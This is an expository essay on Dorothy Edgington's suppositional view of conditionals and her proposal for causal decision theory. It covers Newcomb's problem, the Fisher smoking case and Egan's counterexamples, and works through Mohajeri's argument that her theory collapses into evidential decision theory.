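# Dorothy Edgington on conditionals, causation and decision theory

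## How do evidential and causal decision theory differ, and where do conditionals come in?

Decision theory studies how a person should choose between acts when the results are uncertain. The usual method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome of an act by some measure of how likely that outcome is if the person acts that way, then add up the products. In *Conditionals, Causation, and Decision* (2011), Dorothy Edgington asked what this measure should be. She rejected the well-known answer that it should be the probability of a counterfactual conditional, "if I were to do A, C would result". She proposed instead that it should be the probability, supposing one does the act, that the outcome will be a causal consequence of it. Mohajeri (2024) quotes and criticises this proposal in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*.

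### The dispute over weights

An act's expected value is a weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes. If an act A has possible outcomes C₁, C₂ and so on, exactly one of which will follow, and v(C) is the value of outcome C to the agent, then A's expected value is the sum of each v(C) multiplied by its weight. Evidential and causal decision theorists both accept this formula, and both hold that a rational agent picks an act with the highest expected value. They disagree about which probabilities to use as weights.

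Evidential decision theory (EDT), whose classic statement is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), uses the conditional probability of the outcome given the act:

EV(A) = Σ P(C|A) · v(C)

Here P(C|A) is the probability of C on the supposition that A is true. When P(A) is above zero, it equals P(A and C) divided by P(A). Conditional probabilities measure evidence, and A can be evidence for C without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Landing heads once is some evidence that it will land heads next time, but the first toss doesn't influence the second.

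Causal decision theory (CDT) is a family of theories that rank acts by what the agent expects them to influence, not by what they are evidence for. In its counterfactual version the formula is:

EV(A) = Σ P(A □→ C) · v(C)

A □→ C stands for the counterfactual "if A were done, C would result". Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probabilities of such counterfactuals as weights in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1981, first published in 1978) starts from the thought that a person facing a major decision should ask, of each act, what would happen if she performed it. Gibbard and Harper kept both formulas, using the evidential total to measure how welcome the news of the act would be and the counterfactual total to measure how well the act serves the agent's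 goals.

The two theories lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted she would take both.

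| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the case for an agent who is 95% confident in the prediction and cares only about money. By the EDT formula, one-boxing is worth 950,000 and two-boxing 51,000. For the counterfactual formula, let m be her probability that the million is already in the box. Her choice can't change what is there, so one-boxing is worth 1,000,000m and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000m + 1,000, which is 1,000 more whatever the value of m.

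Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. Defenders of one-boxing point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. Their opponents ask the agent to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and wishes her well. This friend would tell her to take both boxes, whatever was inside. Two-boxers think one-boxers are rich because the million was already in the box, not because they chose well.

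The example that matters most for Edgington, the Fisher case, is less fanciful. In this case, smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because one gene tends to cause both. Whether or not someone has the gene, smoking makes no difference to their chance of cancer. The agent knows this and enjoys smoking. Mohajeri takes the following values from Edgington's paper.

| | Cancer, short life | No cancer, long life |
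|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1 | 11 |
| Quit | 0 | 10 |

A long life is worth 10 and the pleasure of smoking 1. The agent's probability of cancer is 0.6 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she quits. EDT then yields:

- Smoke: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5
- Quit: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8

So by EDT she should quit, although quitting does nothing to protect her. On the counterfactual formula the correlation drops out. Smoking has no effect on cancer, so the probability that she would get cancer if she smoked is just her unconditional probability of getting it, and the same holds for quitting. Call that probability c:

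- Smoke: c × 1 + (1 − c) × 11 = 11 − 10c
- Quit: c × 0 + (1 − c) × 10 = 10 − 10c

The total for smoking is 1 higher than the total for quitting, whatever c is. For instance, if the agent thinks she is as likely to smoke as to quit, c is 0.4 and the totals are 7 for smoking and 6 for quitting.

Evidential theorists have a reply, the "tickle defence". If the gene leads people to smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, the agent can notice whether she has the desire, and from that she can learn everything about the gene that she could learn from her behaviour. Acting on the desire is then no further evidence of cancer, so the two conditional probabilities become equal and EDT also favours smoking. This is a good point about real cases, but it does not apply to the case as stated, where 0.6 and 0.2 are the agent's probabilities after she has taken account of everything she knows. According to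 Mohajeri, Edgington used the Fisher case against EDT. She agreed with the causal theorists that the agent should smoke, but disagreed with Gibbard and Harper about which theory should be used to reach that conclusion.

### Edgington's view of "if"

That disagreement rests on a general account of conditionals that Edgington had defended since the 1980s. Edgington (1986) described a conditional as the outcome of supposing that some possibility is true and considering what else would be the case, or would be likely to be. On this suppositional view, to judge "if A, C" is to judge C on the supposition of A, not to judge whether some further, conditional fact obtains. Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), traces the idea to Frank Ramsey's 1929 remark that two people arguing about "If p, will q?" add p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and argue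 on that basis about q.

Most such judgements are less than certain, and Edgington measures their strength by conditional probability. Suppose that 70% of the balls in a bag are red and that 60% of the red ones have a black spot. Someone about to draw a ball should be 60% confident that it will have a spot if it is red. To reach that figure, she ignores the balls that aren't red and considers what proportion of the red ones have a spot.

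Edgington argues that the 60% cannot be the probability that a proposition, "if the ball is red, it has a spot", is true. Suppose "if A, B" did express a proposition, X. Someone who is certain that A will not happen without B, but unsure whether A will happen, should be certain that if A, B. X must therefore be true in every case except the one where A is true and B is false, which makes it true whenever A is false. Anyone who thinks A unlikely would then have to think X likely, which is wrong. For example, you might be 90% sure that Sue won't get a job offer, and think there is only a 10% chance that she will decline if she gets one. X would have a probability of 91%, but your confidence that she will decline if they offer her the job is 10%.

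Lewis had proved a more general result in 1976, which he restated and strengthened in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (1986). Suppose the proposition "if A, C" always had the probability P(C|A), even as the agent learned things. After learning C, she would have to give it probability 1, and after learning that C is false, probability 0, so its probability now, averaged over the two cases, would be P(C). P(C|A) would then equal P(C) for practically any A and C, and nothing would be evidence for anything else, which is why philosophers call these "triviality results". In the Fisher case, 0.6 would have to equal 0.2. Lewis allowed one way to avoid this, on which "if" expresses a different proposition for each state of belief, but then people with different beliefs would not be assessing the same conditional proposition.

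These results don't refute the counterfactual formula. Gibbard and Harper never wanted P(A □→ C) to equal P(C|A), since their theory can recommend smoking only because the two differ. The results are a problem only for someone who thinks that the right degree of confidence in a conditional is a conditional probability. Many philosophers think this about indicative conditionals ("if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did") but not about counterfactuals ("if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have"), so they can still accept the counterfactual formula. Gibbard was one of them, and held that counterfactuals are a profoundly different kind of sentence.

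### The extension to counterfactuals

In *Counterfactuals*, her presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, Edgington (2008) argued that the suppositional view holds for both indicative and counterfactual conditionals. Her main evidence is how easily "will" turns into "would". A doctor tells Fred she is about 90% sure that the operation will cure him if he has it. Fred declines. With no new information, the doctor then says that the operation would very probably have cured Fred if he had agreed to it. If a conditional probability measures the first judgement, it is hard to see why something else should measure the second.

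Lewis's standard truth conditions for counterfactuals give a strange result here. On his account, A □→ C is true if C is true in all the closest possible worlds where A is true. The doctor knows that the operation could have failed, so on this account she must be certain that "he would have been cured" is false, even though she is 90% confident that he would have been. The same problem arises for a dog that almost always bites strangers, and for the ball you would have drawn from the bag. Edgington asks what fact these 90% judgements could be about, and whether even God could know that you would have picked a spotted ball if you had picked a red one.

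There are two possible repairs. The first puts the probability inside the conditional, so that it is plainly true that Fred would have had a 90% chance of a cure. Edgington answers that the doctor need not believe this either, since she may think that some ways of going ahead had a very low chance of success, and 90% is her overall estimate. The second, Jonathan Bennett's, counts a counterfactual as true when C holds in almost all the relevant worlds. But if "almost all" means 99%, anyone who knows that the chance was 99% should be certain of the conditional, when in fact she is only 99% sure of it.

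Edgington distinguishes the two kinds of conditional by the probabilities they depend on. An indicative depends on one's present beliefs, while a counterfactual usually depends on how likely the consequent C was at an earlier time, when the antecedent A was still open. She uses a missed flight to show that this account of counterfactuals needs a correction. Her car breaks down on the way to the airport, and she tells the mechanic that if she had caught the plane she would be halfway to Paris. The mechanic has heard on the radio that the plane crashed, and replies that she would be dead. The crash was very unlikely beforehand, yet the mechanic seems to be right. Edgington concludes that one must also hold fixed later facts that bear causally on C, provided that they are causally independent of A.

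Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, doubts that numbers attached to sentences without truth values deserve to be called probabilities. One reason is that probabilities should guide bets, and nothing could settle a bet on a sentence that is neither true nor false. The nearest substitute for a bet on "if A, C" is a bet on C that is called off if A doesn't happen. Someone who knows that a die was never tossed will pay nothing for such a bet on its landing above 1, though on Edgington's view she should be 5/6 confident that it would have landed above 1 if tossed. This is awkward for judgements about a settled past. It seems much less awkward for someone who is still deciding, because the antecedent is something she may yet do, so the bet could still go ahead.

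The first consequence for decision theory is that, if counterfactuals are not propositions, the term P(A □→ C) in the counterfactual formula is not the probability of anything. Restoring Lewis's truth conditions makes things worse. On those conditions, if Fred uses the formula to decide whether to have the operation, "If I had it, I would be cured" is certainly false, and so is "If I had it, I would not be cured". Both weights are therefore zero, and the operation gets a value of zero however much Fred values his health. Causal theorists knew of this weakness from simpler cases such as a coin toss, and it is one reason why some of them, including Lewis with his "dependency hypotheses", built versions of the theory without counterfactual conditionals.

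A milder response is to keep the supposition but drop the proposition. The weight on C becomes its probability on the counterfactual supposition that one does A, and Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, make this kind of supposition central to causal decision theory. The suppositional view allows this, but it is difficult to say what the agent should hold fixed when she makes the supposition. Edgington remarks in the 2008 address that, about the future, it can make no difference whether one says "if it rains" or "if it were to rain". If that holds for "if I were to smoke", the smoker's weight for cancer is 0.6 again and the verdict is the same as in EDT. To get c instead, she has to hold her genes fixed because smoking doesn't affect them, which is already a judgement about causes.

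Edgington also argues that no conditional forces a causal reading unless it contains a word such as "produce" or "result". The agent in the Fisher case can say without contradiction that if she smokes she will probably get cancer, and that smoking won't cause it.

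## Why does Edgington reject counterfactuals as the guide to choice?

A causal theorist who is happy with her own truth conditions for counterfactuals can ignore Edgington's doubts about whether counterfactuals are propositions. But in the 2011 paper Edgington also gives an argument that applies even if A □→ C is a proposition with a probability. She first argues, relying on examples that Andy Egan published in 2007, that an agent should use the probability of the counterfactual on the assumption that the agent does the act. She then argues that this probability is just P(C|A), so the counterfactual adds nothing.

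### Egan's examples

Egan (2007), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, agreed with causal theorists that the smoker should smoke, but described cases in which he thought CDT also goes wrong. In Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. Things will go very well for her if she shoots and hits, and very badly if she shoots and misses, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts. If she doesn't shoot, her life will be tolerable. She has been practising and her gun is accurate, so she thinks if she were to shoot, she would hit. But she knows that a certain brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim during them, and that most people who shoot have it.

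Egan set the values at 10 for a hit, −10 for a miss and 0 for not shooting, but gave only rough probabilities. For illustration, suppose Mary's probability of having the lesion is 0.1, rising to 0.9 if she shoots, and that her probability of shooting is 0.05. Suppose also that a shooter with the lesion always misses and one without it always hits. "If I shot, I would hit" is then true just in case she has no lesion. Shooting has these totals:

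- With unconditional weights: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8
- With weights conditional on shooting: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8

CDT uses the unconditional weights, so it favours shooting. Egan thinks this is irrational, since anyone in Mary's position who shoots should expect to miss. Mary is confident in her aim only because she doesn't expect to shoot. If she did expect to shoot, she would have to think she probably had the lesion.

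The Psychopath Button case has the same structure. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without psychopaths, but would much rather live with them than die. He is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, but thinks he probably isn't one, so CDT appears to favour pressing. Egan reported that some people had no clear intuition about Mary's case, but that nearly everyone thought Paul should not press.

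An "Egan case" here means one in which doing the act is evidence that the act will have bad effects. In the Fisher case, by contrast, smoking is evidence of cancer but not evidence that smoking does harm. According to Egan, causal theorists wanted agents to do whatever they expect to bring about the best results, and tried to capture this by holding fixed an agent's present opinions about what her acts would cause. These are different policies when the act itself would give her reason to change those opinions. Egan had no replacement for CDT, and wrote that he wished he had one.

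### From counterfactuals back to conditional probability

Edgington first responds to these examples in a passage that Mohajeri quotes, where she allows that a conditional may normally be independent of its antecedent. In that case P(A □→ C) equals P(A □→ C | A), and it doesn't matter which the agent uses. She writes that when the two differ, as in Egan's examples, "it is the conditional probability that matters". Mary's probability that she would hit if she shot is 0.9, but on the assumption that she shoots it is 0.1, and Edgington would have her use the 0.1.

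Edgington has a good reason to reject counterfactuals as the guide to choice, which Fusco reconstructs in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* as an argument from what the agent can expect to learn. Mary can foresee that if she shoots, she will know that she has shot, and her probability for the lesion will rise from 0.1 to 0.9. When people expect to have more evidence later, they usually treat their later opinions as better informed than their present ones, so Mary should judge shooting by the opinions she would have after shooting.

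But the smoker can also foresee that, once she has smoked, she will think it more likely that she has the gene and will get cancer. Her probability that she would get cancer if she smoked therefore depends on whether she smokes, so the two probabilities differ in the Fisher case as well as in Egan's. A causal theorist will ask why the agent should act on the opinions she expects to have in one case and ignore them in the other.

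The second step makes this problem precise. Edgington observes that, on almost any understanding of the conditional, P(A □→ C | A) = P(C|A). Fusco calls this result the collapse lemma and traces it to Gibbard and Harper's own paper. The proof needs only one principle, that when A is true, A □→ C is true exactly when C is true. This has two halves:

- If A is true, and C would be true if A were, then C is true. This is the ordinary rule of modus ponens.
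- If A and C are both true, then it is true that C would be true if A were. On Lewis's account this holds because no other world is as close to the actual world as the actual world itself. When A is actually true, the closest A-world is the actual one.

It follows that "A, and A □→ C" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "A, and C". If P(A) is above zero, then:

P(A □→ C | A) = P(A and (A □→ C)) / P(A) = P(A and C) / P(A) = P(C|A)

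In Mary's case, the first and last of these are both 0.1. Egan had proved half of the result in a footnote, using modus ponens to show that P(shoot □→ hit | shoot) can't be higher than P(hit | shoot). That was enough to show that Mary should expect to miss if she shoots.

Edgington needs the "almost" because some philosophers reject the second half of the principle. They might deny that a fair coin would land heads if tossed, even when someone tosses it and it lands heads. On that view P(A □→ C | A) can be lower than P(C|A), but it is then too low to serve as the weight for heads, because the counterfactual is false even when the coin lands heads. On Edgington's own suppositional view, the lemma has no proposition to apply to, but the result is much the same because the agent has already supposed that she does A.

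Fusco shows that the collapse recurs in Lewis's version of CDT, which uses counterfactuals about chances, such as "if I tossed this coin, it would have a 50% chance of heads". To find the weight for C, Lewis multiplies the probability of each hypothesis about the chances that the act would produce by the chance of C on that hypothesis, then adds up the results. When the agent conditions on A, the probability that the act *would* produce certain chances becomes the probability that those *are* the chances, given A. If she sets her confidence by what she takes the chances to be, the total is P(C|A) again.

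Suppose a shooter with the lesion has a 20% chance of hitting and one without it has a 90% chance. If we weight these chances by Mary's unconditional probabilities of having the lesion (0.1) and not having it (0.9), the result is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83. If we instead use her probabilities conditional on shooting (0.9 and 0.1), the result is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27, which is how likely she is to hit given that she shoots.

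In the Fisher case, weights conditional on the act therefore give the same totals as EDT, 5 for smoking and 8 for quitting. The first step gives Edgington the verdict she wants about Mary, but not the one she wants about the smoker. To get both, she needs weights that depend on something besides the counterfactual and the supposition that the agent acts.

Fusco suggests two ways for a causal theorist to resist the first step. One is to treat the lemma as showing that Egan's argument restates the old evidential argument. Causal theorists already refuse to judge smoking by what the agent would believe after smoking, and they can refuse here too. The other, which Fusco prefers, is to deny that learning A changes a person's confidence in these counterfactuals in the usual way, by replacing P(X) with P(X|A). Sentences with "might" don't follow this rule. Someone who was certain it wouldn't rain,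 and then accepts that it might, should raise her probability of rain above zero, but conditioning never raises a probability from zero. If counterfactuals about chances are like "might" sentences, then P(A □→ C | A) need not be the agent's confidence in A □→ C once she has acted, and the argument from what she can expect to learn no longer supports the first step.

### Do Egan's cases refute causal decision theory?

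Edgington's first step also assumes that CDT gives the wrong advice in Egan cases. James Joyce denied this in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012). On Joyce's view, an agent should act on CDT's totals only after taking in all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause, including her own inclination to act. Mary starts with a total of 8 for shooting, so she becomes inclined to shoot. Noticing this makes her more confident that she will shoot, and therefore that she has the lesion, which lowers the total for shooting.

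With the illustrative numbers above, this stops when Mary's probability of shooting reaches 0.525. Her probability for the lesion is 0.9 if she shoots and about 0.058 if she doesn't, so at that point it is 0.5 overall, and shooting is worth 0, the same as not shooting. If she became any more inclined to shoot, not shooting would look better and she would draw back. The total of 8 came from stopping the calculation before this point. Joyce holds that once the two options are balanced, she may do either.

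Decision theorists had known about this kind of instability since Gibbard and Harper's story of a man who has an appointment with Death in either Damascus or Aleppo. Armendt (2019) works through the story in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. If the man thinks the appointment is probably in Damascus, CDT favours going to Aleppo. But he takes his going to Aleppo as strong evidence that the appointment is there, so deciding to go gives him a reason to change his mind.

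Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, applies the same idea to Psychopath Button and adds a doubt about the example. If pressing were the rational choice and Paul knew that he was rational, he would know that he was going to press, and he couldn't remain confident that he wasn't a psychopath. To be in the situation Egan describes, Paul would have to think himself irrational. Schwarz gives pressing a value of −90 for a psychopath and 10 for anyone else, and doing nothing a value of 0. If only psychopaths press, the balance point is a 10% inclination to press, because Paul is then 90% confident that he isn't a psychopath and both options are worth 0. Schwarz holds that the theory recommends this state of indecision, not either act.

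Arif Ahmed objects that a person indifferent between two acts has no grounds for being 90% confident that she will do one of them, unless she has given up control over what she does. Schwarz replies that someone choosing between two equally good things can settle on one and be confident that she will take it, while still thinking neither is better. This seems right about someone who has settled on an act, but Paul's 90% is meant to describe someone who hasn't. Schwarz accepts that such an agent may have less control over what she finally does.

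This reply weakens the case for Edgington's first step but doesn't refute it. If Joyce is right, CDT doesn't imply that Mary should shoot, so Murder Lesion is not a plain counterexample. But CDT doesn't imply that she should refrain either. Using the weights conditional on shooting does imply this, because P(lesion | shoot) stays at 0.9 however likely she is to shoot, so the total for shooting stays at −8. Anyone who thinks shooting would be a mistake, rather than one of two permissible choices, still has a reason to prefer the conditional weights.

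Ahmed (2012), in *Push the Button*, raised a more direct problem for Edgington, whose paper he cites. Mohajeri reports that Ahmed took her theory to fit the usual judgements about both Newcomb's problem and Egan cases. Ahmed's argument is that these judgements don't fit together. Call the button in Egan's example A. A second button, B, would also kill all psychopaths, but pressing it costs a small fee and is no evidence that one is a psychopath. Now consider the options in pairs:

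- If the choice is between B and doing nothing, someone confident enough that she isn't a psychopath should press B.
- If she has to press either A or B, the psychopaths will die in either case and A saves her the fee. Pressing A is bad news, but it doesn't make her a psychopath. This is Newcomb's problem again, so a two-boxer should press A.
- If A is better than B and B is better than doing nothing, then A is better than doing nothing.

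Anyone who two-boxes but refuses to press A must therefore prefer A to B, B to doing nothing, and doing nothing to A. Ahmed considers such circular preferences untenable and concludes that Egan's examples don't refute CDT. His earlier paper, *Smokers and psychos* (2010), concludes that if Newcomb cases don't refute CDT, Egan cases don't either.

The table below uses Schwarz's values for the outcomes and illustrative probabilities. The agent's probability of being a psychopath is 0.05. It stays at 0.05 on the supposition that she presses B but rises to 0.95 on the supposition that she presses A.

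| | Psychopath | Not a psychopath | Total, unconditional weights | Total, weights conditional on the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press A | −90 | 10 | 5 | −85 |
| Press B | −91 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither column of totals ranks the options in a circle. With unconditional weights, A is best. With conditional weights, B is best and A is worst, so someone choosing between the two buttons would pay the fee, which is the counterpart of one-boxing. Edgington's first step is therefore consistent when taken alone. Ahmed's argument is a problem only for someone who accepts that step because of Paul and still wants to side with the two-boxers.

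Schwarz rejects the argument because it treats the value of pressing A as the same in every choice. Someone who has to press one of the buttons, and follows CDT, should expect to press A, and so should expect to be a psychopath. Pressing A is then worth about −90 to her and pressing B about −91. When she also has the option of doing nothing, she is undecided and pressing A is worth 0. Her beliefs differ between the two situations, so her preferences in one needn't carry over to the other. This allows a causal theorist to two-box without endorsing pressing the button, but it would not help someone who uses conditional weights. P(psychopath | A) is high by stipulation in both situations, so the value of pressing A hardly changes.

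Another defence of CDT, made in Timothy Luke Williamson's *Causal Decision Theory Is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019), is that people judge Psychopath Button as they do because they dislike risk. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues similarly about unstable cases that include a safe option, where CDT recommends the risky act only for an agent neutral about risk. A causal theorist can therefore either build risk aversion into the theory or dismiss the preference for safety as irrational. If risk aversion explains why people think Paul shouldn't press, his case is no evidence for conditioning on the act. But risk aversion alone can't explain why someone would press B and refuse to press A, because with unconditional weights both carry the same 5% risk of death.

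Harold Noonan accepts Ahmed's link between the two kinds of case but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, he argues that pressing A is irrational, so two-boxing must be irrational too. Noonan thinks the only argument for two-boxing is that it gets the agent more than one-boxing would, whatever the opaque box contains, and nobody can say this of pressing A. Someone who decides to press must admit that she would do better to refrain.

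A causal theorist could use this difference to defend two-boxing and reject pressing, so Noonan needs Ahmed's link to be secure. He considers a version of Schwarz's worry. If all three options are open and the agent becomes convinced she will press A, she must think doing nothing would be better than pressing B, because she now thinks she is a psychopath. Noonan grants this, but insists that she still has her original argument for preferring B to doing nothing. Schwarz's reply implies that she doesn't, since that argument depended on her being confident that she wasn't a psychopath.

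One reaches Noonan's position by applying the first step everywhere and accepting what the collapse lemma implies. Edgington rejects this position because the same weights imply that the agent in the Fisher case should quit.

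## What does she propose instead, and does it differ from evidential decision theory?

Edgington still supposes that the agent does the act, but she asks directly what the act will cause. In a passage that Mohajeri quotes, she says that a causal decision theory "should be up-front about causation". It needs judgements of the form "if I do A, that will bring it about that C" or, more cautiously, "that will contribute to bringing it about". The weight on C is then the probability, assuming the agent does A, that C will be a causal consequence of A.

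Let A ⇒ C stand for the causal proposition "A brings about C, or contributes to bringing it about". Edgington never wrote her proposal as a formula. Mohajeri did so for her, and called the result conditional causal decision theory (CCDT):

EV(A) = Σ P(A ⇒ C | A) · v(C)

The collapse lemma doesn't apply to these weights, because A and C can both happen without A causing C, so P(A ⇒ C | A) can be lower than P(C|A). The agent in the Fisher case may smoke and get cancer, but smoking won't have caused it, so P(smoke ⇒ cancer | smoke) is 0 although P(cancer | smoke) is 0.6. But if Mary shoots and misses, her shooting does bring about the bad result, so P(shoot ⇒ miss | shoot) is the full 0.9. The rule therefore seems to exclude the bad news about smoking and include the bad news about shooting, as Edgington wanted.

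She gives no account of what causation is, and says she doesn't apologise for this. Her precedents include Grice's causal theory of perception and Kripke's causal theory of reference, which use causation to explain something else. Mohajeri replies that her theory can't leave quite so much open, because it needs some general principle about when an act causes a compound outcome. The outcomes in a decision are usually compounds, such as a short life with the pleasure of smoking.

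### The weights in the Fisher case

Edgington suggested that the weights in the Fisher case should be "something like" these:

| Act supposed | Proposition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | She has a short life as a result of smoking | 0 |
| Smoke | It is not the case that she has a short life as a result of smoking | 1 |
| Quit | She has a long life as a result of quitting | 0 |
| Quit | It is not the case that she has a long life as a result of quitting | 1 |

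All four probabilities are correct, since neither act affects her chance of cancer. The difficulty is in matching them with values. Mohajeri works out the totals as follows:

- Smoke: 0 × 1 + 1 × 11 = 11
- Quit: 0 × 10 + 1 × 0 = 0

Edgington concluded that it is rational to smoke. But the gap between the totals is far too large, since the agent gains only a pleasure worth 1 by smoking. "Not a short life as a result of smoking" covers both a long life and a short life caused by the gene, and the calculation gives both the value of a long life. It makes the opposite mistake about quitting, so it compares a smoker who is sure to live long with a quitter who is sure to die young. If the agent disliked smoking, so that it was worth −1 to her, the same method would give 9 for smoking and 0 for quitting, and smoking would still count as rational.

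Mohajeri objects that Edgington picked one component of each act's outcomes without any rule for picking it. She could equally have asked whether smoking brings about a long life, or whether quitting brings about a short one. The answer is again no, and the totals change:

| Component chosen | Smoke | Quit |
|---|---|---|
| Short life | 11 | 10 |
| Long life | 1 | 0 |

Edgington used a short life for smoking and a long life for quitting, which gives 11 for smoking and 0 for quitting. The opposite choice gives 1 for smoking and 10 for quitting, so it recommends quitting. If the same component is used for both acts, smoking comes out ahead by exactly 1 whichever component it is, which may be the start of a rule. Its use would be limited, however, because, as Mohajeri points out, the method gives all the remaining weight to "the other" outcome and so only makes sense when an act has just two.

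### Mohajeri's arguments for a collapse

Because of these problems, Mohajeri, whose paper appeared online in 2023 and in print in 2024, treats the general formula as Edgington's theory and sets her calculation aside. The paper argues that the formula always agrees with EDT. Its main argument has three premises:

- If A brings about C, and the agent does A, then C happens. P(A ⇒ C | A) can therefore never be higher than P(C|A).
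- If A brings about one part of C, and the whole of C happens, then A has brought about C or contributed to it.
- Every possible outcome of A includes something that A causes.

The second and third premises imply that A ⇒ C is true whenever the agent does A and C happens. So P(A ⇒ C | A) can't be lower than P(C|A) either. The two are therefore equal, and CCDT gives the same totals as EDT.

In the Fisher case, smoking does nothing to shorten the agent's life, but it causes the pleasure in "a short life with the pleasure of smoking", so by the second premise it contributes to that whole outcome. That outcome therefore has a weight of 0.6, and a long life with the pleasure has a weight of 0.4. Quitting causes the absence of the pleasure, so the weights on a short life and a long life without it are 0.2 and 0.8. These are EDT's weights, so CCDT also recommends quitting, which has a value of 8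 against 5 for smoking.

Mohajeri argues that one can always make the third premise true by describing the outcomes in more detail. The added effect need not be one the agent cares about, and the absence of something can count as an effect. If adding detail must leave the values of the acts unchanged, CCDT has to agree with EDT under the original description too. Mohajeri makes an exception for acts that might have no influence on the world at all, because CCDT can't evaluate them, and concludes that the two theories agree whenever CCDT can evaluate the acts.

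The other argument uses only the first premise. The probabilities P(C|A) add up to 1, and no causal weight can be higher than the corresponding P(C|A). If any causal weight is lower, the weights add up to less than 1, and the total is no longer a weighted average of the values of the outcomes.

This fault can change which act a theory recommends. In *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Schwarz (2021) finds it in an earlier theory by Jordan Howard Sobel, which also appears to count only causal consequences. When the weights add up to less than 1, they pull the value of an act towards 0. Suppose one act has a 50% chance of bringing about an outcome worth 10, and otherwise leaves the agent with what she would have had anyway, worth 4. Another act is certain to bring about an outcome worth 6. The first act is worth 7 on average, so she should choose it. But if only what an act brings about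 gets any weight, the first act scores 5 and the second 6, so the theory recommends the second. Now subtract 4 from all the values, which makes no difference to what she prefers. The first act scores 3 and the second 2, so the theory now recommends the first, merely because the zero point has moved.

Edgington could resist the main argument by denying that causing a part amounts to causing the whole. Schwarz gives this some support. He denies that an entire possible world can be a causal consequence of an act, since much of that world's history comes before the act. Similarly, it is odd to say that smoking brought about a short life with the pleasure of smoking when the gene caused the short life. The premise about parts and wholes is more plausible in Edgington's cautious wording. Someone who adds the last signature to a petition contributes to its having a hundred signatures, although others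 wrote the first ninety-nine.

The formula still fails if we deny the premise. Smoking has no effect on how long she lives, so it would then bring about neither a short life with the pleasure nor a long life with it. Both weights for smoking would be 0, as would both weights for quitting. The formula would rank smoking and quitting equally, and Mohajeri's other argument would apply.

She could also reject the demand that more detailed descriptions leave the advice unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reason for the demand, in the parallel case of dividing up the possible states of the world. If different accurate descriptions of a decision favour different acts, then being best under one of them doesn't show that an act is the solution. Restricting the descriptions has a precedent, since Lewis allowed only dependency hypotheses as the states in his formula, but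 it wouldn't help Edgington with the Fisher case. The outcomes there already include the pleasure of smoking, and they have to, because it is the agent's only reason to smoke.

The demand does expose an oddity in the formula, whose totals can change when the outcomes include a detail the agent doesn't care about. For example, an agent might get no pleasure from smoking and care only about whether her life is long (10) or short (0). If the outcomes are just "long life" and "short life", neither act causes either, so both totals are 0. If each outcome also specifies whether her ashtray is full or empty, then by the part-to-whole premise the weights become the ordinary conditional probabilities, and the totals are 4 for smoking and 8 for quitting. Mohajeri thinks the more detailed description is the right one because only its weights add up to 1. One could also conclude that it is a mistake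 to multiply the value of a whole outcome by the probability that the act contributed to it.

### Is there a proper way of averaging?

Edgington has conceded part of the criticism. Mohajeri's first footnote quotes an email in which Edgington says that her calculation "is not a proper way of averaging the values of the different outcomes". She hoped there was a proper way, consistent with the earlier claims of her paper. Nobody seems to have published one in reply to Mohajeri. In September 2025, Mohajeri's paper was the latest entry in PhilArchive's list of works citing Edgington's.

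One possible repair, which neither Edgington nor Mohajeri proposes, is to stop weighing whole outcomes. Suppose the agent cares about several things separately, such as a long life and the pleasure of smoking, and their values add up. The theory could then count each of these components only so far as the act brings it about:

EV(A) = Σ P(A ⇒ B | A) · v(B), where each B is a single component

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar formula that uses the probabilities of counterfactuals. In its example, an agent values health at 4 and wisdom at 8, and an act gives a 50% chance of each. Weighting each value by its probability and adding the results gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, the same as averaging over the four combinations of having or lacking health and wisdom.

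The repair avoids both of Mohajeri's arguments. An agent can have both health and wisdom, so there is no reason why the weights on components should add up to 1. And because the length of the smoker's life is now a separate item, causing the pleasure no longer makes smoking answerable for it. The results are the ones Edgington wanted:

- In the Fisher case, smoking brings about the pleasure, worth 1, and quitting brings about nothing the agent values, so the totals are 1 and 0.
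- In Murder Lesion, shooting brings about the hit or the miss, so it still gets −8, and not shooting gets 0.

The trouble comes with Newcomb's original problem. The agent's choice doesn't put the million in the opaque box, but if the million is there, taking the box does bring about her having it. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

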